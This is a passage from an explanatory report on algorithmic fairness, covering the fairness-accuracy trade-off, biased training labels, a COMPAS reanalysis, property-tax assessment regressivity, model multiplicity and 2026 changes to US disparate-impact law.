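| Rodolfa and colleagues, four programmes | Equal recall | Highest scores, same number of places | Precision | At most 1 point |
| Goethals and colleagues, six datasets | Equal selection rates | Highest scores, same number of places | Precision | 0.1 to 6.9 points |
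| Goethals and colleagues, six datasets | Equal recall | Highest scores, same number of places | Precision | 0 to 1.4 points |
| Narla, law students | Equal selection rates | Threshold of 1/2 | Accuracy | 1.0 to 15.9 points |

Some of the differences in accuracy loss come from the choice of fairness criterion. On every dataset that Goethals and colleagues used, requiring equal recall (equal opportunity) reduced accuracy less on average than requiring equal selection rates, because it usually required fewer swaps. The order can reverse if the model predicts poorly for one group. When they added random noise to the features of the disadvantaged group in the Adult income data, the loss from equal recall rose faster than the loss from equal selection rates. The noise lowered recall in that group, and the only way to match it was to select less accurately in the other group.

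Other experiments on the Adult data changed one condition at a time. Reducing the difference in base rates reduced the loss, especially under equal selection rates, as the theoretical results on decision thresholds suggest. Making the disadvantaged group smaller also reduced the loss, since fewer places had to move from one group to the other. The small size of the disadvantaged group may explain why the law-school dataset had a low average loss despite a substantial difference in base rates.

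Adding noise to everyone's features also reduced the accuracy loss, because a model that predicts poorly has less accuracy to lose. The largest average loss, 6.9 points, was on photographs of celebrities, where the model was the best of the six at telling positive and negative cases apart. A small loss may therefore mean only that the model was weak to begin with.

The size of the initial disparity matters because a constraint doesn't reduce accuracy if the model already satisfies it. The disparity depends partly on which groups the researcher compares. In Cruz and Hardt's income task, the most accurate model had a gap in error rates of 0.38 across four racial groups, but only 0.16 when they kept just the white and black groups. With those two groups, the gap was below 0.01 in two of the five census tasks, so a researcher who used those two tasks as benchmarks would find that enforcing separation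 barely reduced accuracy. Correction can also make a small gap larger. In Narla's evaluations, equalising selection rates widened the gap in three of the four cases where it had started below 0.05.

The strictness of the constraint also has a large effect, since the changes that reduce accuracy least come first. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that halving the violation of independence on the Adult data lowered accuracy by only about 2%. On COMPAS, some models improved independence by up to a third with almost no loss of accuracy, but elsewhere on the fairness-accuracy frontier, small improvements came with falls in accuracy of nearly a third. Requiring exact equality can reduce accuracy especially sharply for separation, because it may force a developer to make some decisions at random. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing the groups'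 error rates to differ by 0.05 removed the need for randomness.

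## Can fairness constraints raise accuracy when the training data are biased?

The studies in the last section all measured accuracy against recorded outcomes. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) describes this as label alignment, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches the label in the data, even if the label is wrong.

Training data can misrepresent the outcome of interest in two main ways. Under label bias, a person's record is wrong or describes something other than that outcome, such as an arrest instead of an offence. Under selection bias, each record may be correct, but some kinds of people are missing more often than others. Either bias can make a fairness constraint appear to reduce accuracy more than it does, because the proof that constraints reduce accuracy assumes that the training data match the outcomes and population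 used to judge the model.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) discuss an extreme case, an earlier mortgage study, in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. The study's model was trained on American mortgage applications from 2019, with the lender's decision to approve or reject as the label. A constraint that nearly equalised approval rates lowered accuracy by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. But accuracy here meant agreement with lenders' past decisions, so approving many more Black applicants was bound to lower it. The data can't show whether the roughly 7,800 additional Black applicants the model approved would have repaid.

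### How equal opportunity can correct the records

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked whether a fairness constraint could help a developer who cares only about accuracy on the true outcome. In their model, group A's records are correct, but some of group B's positive cases are missing or mislabelled as negative. They assume the best rule selects the same share of each group and is equally likely to be wrong about everyone.

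Suppose there are 2,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, half have a true risk of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The best rule selects everyone at 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. Now suppose a random half of group B's positive cases are labeled negative in the training data.

| Group B | People | True positive cases | Recorded positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 200 |
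| Risk 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 50 |

Only 40% of the people in group B with risk 0.8 now have a positive label, so the rule that best fits the records rejects everyone in group B. Its true positive rate, measured on the records, is 0.80 in group A and 0 in group B. An equal opportunity constraint requires these rates to be equal. Rejecting everyone in group A too would equalise them, but it would add 600 apparent mistakes. Selecting the people in group B with risk 0.8 adds only 100, so the learner does that instead.

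| Rule | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the records | 78.3% | 70.0% |
| Best fit with equal opportunity | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Reject everyone | 58.3% | 50.0% |

The constraint raised accuracy by 10 points, but a developer who looked only at the records would conclude that it had lowered accuracy by 3.3 points.

Equal opportunity works here because the bias affects positive cases at random. The remaining positive cases are a representative sample of all those in group B, so true positive rates measured on them are still correct. The same is true of selection bias. If four in five of group B's positive cases never entered the data, the records at risk 0.8 would contain 80 positive and 100 negative cases, and an unconstrained learner would again reject the group. But the best rule would still select 80 of the 100 remaining positive cases, the same rate as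 in group A.

Blum and Stangl proved that constrained learning recovers the best rule if two inequalities hold. Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate, ν is the share of group B's positive cases with the wrong label, and β₊ and β₋ are the shares of its positive and negative cases that enter the data:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

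The first ensures that the best rule fits the records better than rejecting everyone does, and the second ensures that it fits them better than selecting everyone does. If group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, group A's correct records outweigh group B's distorted ones, so both hold for any amount of this kind of bias.

When group B is too large, the constraint can lower true accuracy. If group B made up 80% of the population in the example, the constrained learner would reject everyone in both groups. True accuracy would be 50%, compared with 56% without the constraint.

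### Different biases call for different constraints

Separation, which also requires equal false positive rates, works in the example with missing positive cases because group B's negative cases are intact. It fails when positive cases are mislabelled as negative, because it then excludes the best rule. Of the 750 people in group B with a negative label, 300 have a risk of 0.8, so the best rule appears to have a false positive rate of 0.40 in group B, compared with 0.20 in group A.

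Requiring equal selection rates produces the opposite pattern. When positive cases are missing, the best rule selects 180 of the 600 people recorded in group B, or 30%, against 50% in group A, so the constraint excludes that rule. Blum and Stangl say the constraint is also inadequate for mislabelling, but the example contradicts that claim. Mislabelling removes no one from the data, so the best rule still selects half of each group, and it fits the records better than any other rule with equal selection rates.

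Developers can sometimes reweight the training data instead of imposing a constraint. Blum and Stangl also considered giving group B's recorded positive cases more weight, until positive cases make up the same share of the weighted data in group B as in group A. In the mislabelling example, the weight is 3. The 200 positive cases at risk 0.8 then count as 600 against 300 negative ones, so the learner selects these people. At risk 0.2, the 50 positive cases count as 150 against 450 negative ones, so it rejects them.

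Reweighting fails when two biases offset each other in the share of positive labels. Suppose 300 of 1,200 people in group B are positive cases and the features identify them perfectly. If the data lose two thirds of the negative cases and mislabel half of the positive ones, 150 of the 600 remaining records have a positive label. That is still one quarter, the correct share, so the weights don't change. But the 300 positive cases are now evenly divided between the two labels, so selecting them gives the same training error as rejecting them. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule here.

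### The same records can support opposite conclusions

The benefit depends on assumptions that a developer usually can't check using the biased data. Suppose the records in the first example are correct, and the true risks in group B are 0.4 and 0.1. The training data are the same as before, but the constraint now lowers true accuracy from 78.3% to 75.0% instead of raising it from 70% to 80%.

Blum and Stangl avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the groups have equal base rates, so any difference in the records is a sign of bias. They acknowledge that this may not be realistic everywhere, but point to offences that appear to be equally common in different groups despite very different arrest rates. For these offences, the assumption rests on evidence from outside the arrest records. A developer who imposes equal opportunity to improve accuracy without such evidence is only assuming that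 the records are biased.

The kind of bias makes a large difference in practice. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared kinds of bias by altering the training data for logistic regressions and other models. Changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative harmed equal opportunity much more than leaving out some of the group's members. Even when label bias was weak, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely was better for fairness than including it.

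### Other distributions and families of models

Blum and Stangl's example has only two levels of risk, and the learner may use any rule. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relaxed both restrictions. They first showed that the bias turns a true risk of t in group B into a recorded rate of

(1 − ν)t / (t + c(1 − t)), where c = β₋/β₊

This turns a risk of 0.8 into 0.40 in the mislabelling example and 0.44 in the missing-cases example. A higher true risk always gives a higher recorded rate, so the bias keeps people in group B in the right order and only makes the usual threshold too strict for them. The most accurate rule satisfying equal opportunity sets a separate threshold for each group, which can undo the distortion.

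Using this formula, Sharma and Deshpande proved that Blum and Stangl's inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. They then let the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half. They state that equal base rates and equal selection rates are enough for this result, but the best rule must also satisfy equal opportunity. Suppose the best rule selects half of each group and is wrong about 20% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Both base rates are one half, but the true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.9, so the equal opportunity constraint excludes it even when the data are perfect.

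For arbitrary distributions of risk, they compare the learned rule with one that may decline to decide, at a penalty δ per person. The best such rule declines for anyone whose risk is between δ and 1 − δ. If this rule satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides about, and the two inequalities hold with δ in place of η, constrained learning makes the same decisions about all of those people. The theorem guarantees nothing about people with risks between δ and 1 − δ, and there may be many of them.

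Their most general result applies to any family of models. It requires the best model in the family to satisfy equal opportunity and to be robust, meaning that it remains the best when the outcome probabilities change by a small amount, ε. For mislabelling alone, their conditions reduce to rν ≤ ε. If a third of the population is in group B and half of its positive cases are mislabelled, ε must be at least 0.17, which is demanding. For missing data, the shares of positive and negative cases that enter the data must be within a factor of 1 ± ε of each other. The theorem therefore covers a group largely missing from the data, but not one that is missing mostly its positive cases.

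All these results assume that the best rule for the true outcome satisfies the constraint. The constraint can't recover the best rule if the groups' true risks are distributed as in the running example, where equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 1.6 points on perfect data. Sharma and Deshpande say that their bias models are too simple to represent historical and social biases accurately.

### When the population differs from the training data

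Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) studied selection bias more generally in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* In the simplest case, the training data contain two groups in the wrong proportions, but any given model's average loss within each group is the same on the training data as it will be in use. They first consider the constraint of equal average loss across groups.

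Suppose that ordinary training produces error rates of 10% in the majority and 30% in the minority, while the constrained model has an error rate of 18% in both. Enforcing the constraint then improves overall accuracy only if the majority's share of the population in use is below

(0.30 − 0.18) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.60

The constraint raises the overall error from 12% to 18% if the majority makes up 90% of the population, as it might in the training data, but lowers it from 20% to 18% if the two groups are the same size. A constraint that equalised the errors only by making the majority's predictions worse would not lower the overall error in any population.

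They also considered a constraint close to separation, which equalises average loss among people with the same outcome. The general condition for recovering the best model is geometric. It divides the difference between the training data and the population into two parts, one that the constraint cancels and a remainder that must be small enough not to change which model is best.

The remainder is zero if the training data have the wrong mix of groups within each outcome but the right overall share of people with the outcome. For a given outcome, any model that satisfies the constraint has the same loss in every group, so its overall loss doesn't depend on the mix of groups. Ranking these models by their loss on the training data therefore gives the correct order. But if the overall share of people with the outcome is wrong, training can still select the wrong model. Maity and colleagues constructed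 a case in which the best model for the population satisfies the constraint, yet enforcing the constraint on the training data produces a less accurate model than ordinary training does.

They tested the favourable case on ProPublica's data, using four groups defined by gender and by whether a defendant was white. They trained two logistic regressions 100 times each, one with a strict separation constraint and the other with a loose one. The table shows average accuracy on test data with the original mix of groups and on test data in which all four groups were equally common.

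| | Original mix | Equal group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Loose constraint | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Strict constraint | 66.0% | 65.2% |

The strict constraint lowers accuracy by 0.8 points in one population and raises it by 1.8 in the other. But the second population is hypothetical, and a developer who knew in advance that it was the right one could instead weight the training records to match it. Accuracy in both columns is also measured against recorded reoffending as if the records were correct, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of label bias.

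### Does the COMPAS evidence show an overstated cost?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that label bias explains much of the apparent loss of accuracy from fairness constraints in criminal justice. When they required equal selection rates on COMPAS data, accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points for Black people (a relative drop of 30.93%) and 3.7 points for everyone else (4.51%). According to the article's appendix, the label in their classification tasks was COMPAS's own risk score, divided into high and low. These accuracy figures therefore appear to measure agreement with COMPAS, not with later arrests.

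They also compared the models' ratings with records of reoffending over two years. The results below follow from their counts, which cover 621 Black people and 623 others.

| | Black people, before | Black people, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates: accuracy | 72.6% | 59.4% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| Equal selection rates: rated low risk | 65% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
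| Separation: accuracy | 74.6% | 74.2% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Separation: rated low risk | 52% | 75% | 78% | 90% |

The model with equal selection rates equalised them by rating nearly everyone low risk. Overall accuracy fell by 8.3 points. Rating everyone low risk would have been almost as accurate, at 57.8% for Black people and 71.3% for others. A court could instead have equalised the rates by taking the original model's ratings and moving 136 of the 218 Black people rated high risk, chosen at random, to low risk, for an expected loss of 4.6 points. Much of the 8.3-point loss therefore comes from this particular model rather than from equalising the rates.

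Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the results for separation as equivalent, but the loss with separation was 1 point or less in each group. This was partly because the model didn't fully satisfy the criterion on these records. Among people who reoffended, it still rated 51% of Black people and 72% of others as low risk.

They mainly argue that these losses don't measure what a court cares about. The court wants to know whether someone will commit a violent crime, but COMPAS predicts any new misdemeanour or felony. Its developers also learn about offences from arrests, which depend partly on policing. Among other evidence, they cite estimates that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests in the United States but only 12.5% of illegal drug users. They argue that a fairness constraint doesn't reduce public safety if it corrects for about as much bias as the arrest data contain, but concede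 that it could correct too much or too little.

This argument shows that a constrained model can lose accuracy on arrest records without losing accuracy about crime, but not that it predicts crime better. With equal selection rates, the model rated 204 more Black people low risk, of whom 143 had been rearrested and 61 had not. Even if none of the 61 had committed the relevant offence, at least 41 of the 143 must not have committed it either for the constrained model to predict offending at least as well as the unconstrained one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have no data on how many had committed it.

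Whether lowering Black people's risk ratings corrects an error also depends on how the arrest records are biased. It does if police arrest innocent Black people. But if police mainly catch a larger share of Black offenders, the errors in the records are undetected offences by other people. Correcting these would mean raising other people's ratings, but the constrained model lowered those ratings too. The article also estimates that COMPAS scores are 12% to 19% higher for Black people than for otherwise similar people, but this comparison can't show who offended.

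The evidence is weakest on violent offending, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai discuss but never measure. They say a constrained model may predict violent crime more accurately. Since violent crime is much rarer than rearrest for any offence, a model that rates 98% of people low risk would probably look accurate at predicting it, even if the model could not tell dangerous people from others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used arrests for violent crime and estimated that equal detention rates would increase such crime by 9%. Their estimate also depends on arrest records, but it covers only violent crime, so the objection that the records count minor offences does not apply.

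### Tests with cleaner labels

The best evidence comes from data with two labels for each person, one probably biased and one closer to the truth. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used records of 856 students that included both people's guesses about how well each student would do at school and the students' actual results. They trained models on the guesses, using ten different fairness methods, and scored them on both labels. Fairer models tended to be less accurate when measured against the guesses, but fairness and accuracy tended to improve together when measured against the actual results.

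This is what Blum and Stangl's theory predicts when labels are biased, and nobody designed the bias here to suit the theory. But the evidence comes from a single small dataset. Defrance and colleagues note that such datasets are rare and that some bias probably remains in the actual results. Researchers can create larger tests by corrupting the labels in ordinary datasets, but the original labels may be biased too. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023), which used this approach, warns that no one can determine the unbiased labels.

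*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) tests an alternative to fairness constraints on the same student data. Its classifier predicts the true label, and a short probabilistic program describes how bias turns true labels into recorded ones. In the mislabelling example, the program would halve group B's predicted rates before comparing them with the records, so a prediction of 0.8 would match a recorded rate of 0.4. After training, the developer discards the program and uses the classifier alone. When scored against the students' actual results, this method did better than standard fairness methods. Scoring against the biased labels made the standard methods look better than they were.

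The program requires the strength of the bias as an input. Adriaensen and colleagues found that if the developer estimates this from the biased records along with the classifier, there is no longer a unique best classifier, the same ambiguity as before. They instead use outside knowledge or a small sample in which both labels are available. Such a sample can be very informative. In the mislabelling example, a third of group B's negative labels are wrong, so checking 30 of them should reveal about ten errors, compared with none if the records were correct.

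## Can better data or a different model reduce disparities at no cost?

Even when the labels are accurate, a model may use too few features or be too simple. Fixing either problem can both raise accuracy and reduce disparities.

Suppose one developer in the running example has a model that can't distinguish people at risk 0.1 from people at risk 0.6 in group B. The outcome occurs for 27% of these 900 people, so the model rejects them all. A second developer's model has the same weakness in group A instead. The outcome occurs for 40% of the 500 people at those two levels in group A, so it rejects them all too.

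| | Can't distinguish 0.1 from 0.6 in group B | Can't distinguish 0.1 from 0.6 in group A | Distinguishes all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (A, B) | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.40 |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate (A, B) | 0.97, 0.27 | 0.69, 0.82 | 0.97, 0.82 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 78% | 81% |

If the first developer finds a feature that separates the two levels, accuracy rises by 3 points and the gap in selection rates falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The developer can improve both at once because the first model lies well inside the fairness-accuracy frontier. Accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only once a model reaches that frontier.

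The second model is already as accurate as any rule with a gap of 0.10 can be, at 78%. Adding the missing feature would raise its accuracy by the same 3 points but widen its gap from 0.10 to 0.40. Better data can therefore increase a disparity as well as reduce it.

The frontier depends on the available data. If the first developer already had the feature but used too simple a model, better training would bring the model closer to the existing frontier. If nobody had collected the feature, the model might have been the best available, and collecting the feature would move the frontier. Neither change sacrifices accuracy, although new data cost money.

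### Fairer property taxes from better predictions

American counties tax homes in proportion to an official estimate of their market value, called an assessment. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* compares assessments with prices in 26 million sales of single-family homes between 2018 and 2023, in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties.

Its measure of unfairness is regressivity, which means that owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. Suppose two homes sell for $100,000 and $400,000, but the county assesses them at $120,000 and $360,000. At a tax rate of 1%, the first owner pays 1.2% of the home's value and the second pays 0.9%. One way to measure this is the log coefficient, which is β in the regression

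log(assessed value / sale price) = α + β log(sale price)

A negative β means assessments are regressive, and in this example β is −0.21. Another measure, the price-related differential, is the average ratio of assessed value to price divided by the ratio of average assessed value to average price. Here it is 1.05/0.96 = 1.09, which is above the study's threshold of 1.03 for regressive assessments. By the log coefficient, 98% of counties had regressive assessments.

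Independence, separation and sufficiency all compare groups defined by an attribute such as race. Regressivity compares homes by price, the outcome being predicted, and measures whether errors change as the price rises. Economists call the underlying principle vertical equity, which holds that people in different situations should receive appropriately different treatment. Perfect accuracy would satisfy vertical equity, but it would violate independence if base rates differ between groups.

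Assessors usually know less about a home than its buyer does, and estimates based on sparse data tend towards the county average. Assessments are therefore too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. To test whether more information helps, the researchers trained two linear models in each of 2,059 counties. Both used the timing of the sale and three characteristics of the property, such as its size and year of construction. The second model also used between one and twelve more characteristics. They tested the models on the most recent year of sales, which they had kept out of training.

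Accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The study's statement that gains in accuracy and fairness coincide more than 99% of the time is based on these 908 counties. The statement doesn't cover the other 1,151, where at least one change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The simpler models in this experiment may have been worse than the methods counties use, so the researchers ran a second experiment in 1,619 counties, leaving out states that cap increases in assessments. They trained random forests to predict prices from the current assessment and the time of sale, then added Census data on the neighbourhood, such as education, income and unemployment, but not race. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties, improving together in 229 and moving in opposite directions in nine.

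Using the Census data also lowered average assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. The researchers had no data on individual owners' race, so they couldn't tell whether Black owners benefited. Sale prices may understate the value of homes in these neighbourhoods, which would be a form of label bias.

Many assessors could probably make similar improvements. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models. Cook County, Illinois, adopted a model based on decision trees that year and has since cut taxes by more than a billion dollars for owners in the bottom 70% of the price range.

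### When accuracy and regressivity diverge

The study proves that a gain in accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain in fairness. When one model replaces another, the change in the log coefficient is

change in β = (change in V + change in b² − change in M) / (2 × variance of log prices)

V is the variance of the predicted log prices, b is their average error, and M is their mean squared error. (In the study, the b² term has a minus sign, but the definition of mean squared error implies a plus. The main text also omits the division by the variance of log prices, which changes the size of the result but not its sign.) A more accurate model with the same average error is more regressive whenever V falls by more than M does, which can happen if the new predictions are closer together.

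Suppose log prices have a variance of 0.25, and a county's log assessments are right on average at every price but have random errors with a variance of 0.05. These assessments aren't regressive (β = 0). Moving each log assessment a sixth of the way towards the average log price would reduce the mean squared error from 0.050 to 0.042, but it would make the assessments regressive (β = −0.17).

Appeals can have a similar effect. In Cook County between 2021 and 2023, owners in the top fifth of the price range appealed four times as often as those in the bottom fifth. Successful appeals usually lower an assessment, so they can correct errors while making the system more regressive.

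The formula also helps to explain why the two measures nearly always improved together. Suppose a model is calibrated on the log scale, so that homes with the same predicted log price have that log price on average. V then equals the variance of log prices minus M, and the log coefficient becomes

β = −M / variance of log prices

For a calibrated model, regressivity is the unexplained share of the variation in prices, so any gain in accuracy reduces it. Training that minimises squared error tends to produce this kind of calibration. The main results use percentage errors and the price-related differential, so the formula applies to them only approximately. But the formula still suggests that the study offers little evidence about criteria such as equal selection rates, which don't follow from accuracy in this way.

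The researchers leave open whether assessors would eventually reach a frontier where accuracy and fairness conflict. They would if fairness is measured by the log coefficient, β, and accuracy by mean squared error. If the available features explain 80% of the variation, the most accurate assessments have a β of −0.20. An assessor could bring β to zero by moving each prediction 25% further from the average, but this would raise the mean squared error by a quarter.

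### Equally accurate models with different disparities

The two developers' models at the start of this section are equally accurate, but the gap in selection rates is seven times as large in one as in the other. Researchers call the existence of such alternatives model multiplicity. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) gives a formal definition of one kind, predictive multiplicity. It exists if some model φ satisfies

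R(φ) − R(φ_best) ≤ ε

and makes a different prediction from the best model for at least one person. R is the error rate, and ε is a small permitted loss. One reason to allow some loss is that a model slightly less accurate on the training data may be equally accurate on new data.

Two measures describe how much the models disagree. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one permitted model gives a different prediction from the best model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the developer switched from the best model to a single permitted alternative. With an ε of 3 points, both 78% models are permitted alternatives to the 81% model. Each gives a different prediction from the 81% model for 300 of the 2,000 people, and the two groups of 300 don't overlap, so among these three models the discrepancy is 15% and the ambiguity is 30%.

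Models can also make the same predictions using different variables. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made the same prediction for every applicant, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. Replacing one with the other would not change any disparity, but it could matter to a court because only one uses gender.

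*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer can almost certainly find a model with smaller disparities and practically the same accuracy, even though finding the *least* discriminatory model is difficult. This is plausible for a model well inside the frontier. But a different model with the same accuracy doesn't necessarily have a smaller disparity. The second developer can't reduce the gap below 0.10 without losing accuracy, and the 81% model has no equally accurate alternative, because every other rule makes more mistakes.

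If the developer of the 81% model accepts a one-point loss in accuracy, or 20 extra mistakes, they can reject 100 of the people at risk 0.6 in group A and narrow the gap in selection rates by ten points, from 0.40 to 0.30.

Zeng and colleagues more than halved one disparity in experiments with photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy, but Narla's three unconstrained models of bar exam results had nearly identical racial gaps in selection rates. Trying a few standard algorithms may therefore show little of how much disparities can vary between models.

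### Limited data make the search unreliable

A developer has to estimate both accuracy and disparity from a finite sample. Suppose two models are equally accurate but disagree about 10% of people. On a test set of 2,000 people, their measured accuracies would typically differ by about 0.7 percentage points (√(0.1/2,000)) by chance. The test set would need about 16,000 people for a true loss of half a point to be twice the typical chance difference.

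When a developer searches through many models, the one that looks fairest may look that way only by chance. Suppose a developer compares the current model with 100 alternatives that have the same true gap in selection rates as it does. If the test set has 1,000 people in each group and each alternative makes a different decision from the current model for about 10% of them, chance typically changes the measured gap by about 0.014. If these chance differences are independent, the best-looking alternative will appear to reduce the gap by about 0.035, even though its true gap is no smaller. The developer can guard against this by testing the chosen model on data not used in the search, but that leaves fewer records for training.

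### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, covers disparate impact. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991.

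In a disparate-impact trial, the worker or applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker or applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would cause less disparity.

Model multiplicity is relevant to the third step. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that if many equally accurate models exist, a firm can often choose one with less disparate impact. At the time, several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for such alternatives while developing their algorithms.

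The law sets no numerical limit on how much less accurate an alternative may be. In one formulation, the Supreme Court required an alternative that "serves the entity's legitimate needs", which might allow a small loss of accuracy. The strictest recent reading, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026), requires the alternative to be "equally effective", taking cost and other burdens into account. Under this reading, an employer may refuse a less effective alternative, and the employer's judgement prevails if the alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

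Under this reading, even a loss of half a point could defeat a claim. Limited test data make the standard even harder to meet, because an employer could often argue that an alternative that tied with its model in testing is actually slightly worse. The opinion also makes the second step easier for employers by requiring only that a practice be a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. It presumes that aptitude tests and similar selection procedures are job-related, so an employer could probably defend most models that predict job performance without reaching the third step.

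### Why thresholds set by group are a separate problem

A less discriminatory model can apply the same rule to everyone, whereas post-processing usually sets a different threshold for each group. Under the equal opportunity thresholds in the running example, two people with a score of 0.5 would get different decisions if they were in different groups. If the groups are races, this is disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to reduce a disparity.

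Section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests or use different cutoff scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Cruz and Hardt found that setting a separate threshold for each group matched or beat every other method they tested, so the method that loses the least accuracy may be illegal for employers to use.

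The rules may also affect how a developer chooses among models that treat everyone alike. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better on it. The Court reasoned that the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

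On that view, a developer who picks one of two equally accurate models *because* it narrows a racial gap could face a claim of disparate treatment. Yet under the same opinion, an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative counts as evidence of discrimination. A developer who adds a feature to improve accuracy, and narrows the gap as a result, faces less legal risk because the change has a purpose unrelated to race.

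### The law in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department says the June opinion helps implement Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in April 2025 to end the use of disparate impact across federal agencies. The opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, and workers can still bring their own claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, is also preparing to withdraw its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

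Lending rules have changed more sharply. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test" for disparate impact, which had been in the regulation since 1977, and states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. It also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes, which some lenders had used to reduce disparities. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

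Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community development organisations sued on 29 October to overturn these changes. It was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

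The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the interpretation of disparate impact law to the courts. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for programmes that receive federal money.

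National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that state disparate-impact claims survive the June opinion. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules for lenders. Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment.

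## Is calibration by group enough, and is accuracy the right yardstick?

Disparate-impact law doesn't specify which statistical criterion a fair model has to meet. If calibration by group were the only criterion, fairness would seldom conflict with accuracy, because ordinary training usually produces models that are nearly calibrated by group. But philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether calibration is enough, or even necessary, and some doubt that measured accuracy is the right thing to weigh against fairness.

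### The case for calibration

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested eleven proposed criteria by looking for a perfectly fair predictor that violates them. In the example, each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random to one of two rooms. A person's score is the number on their coin, and the prediction is "heads" if that number is above 0.5. No other method predicts as well, and the predictor doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room, since the room has no influence on the score.

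| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share predicted heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| False omission rate | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

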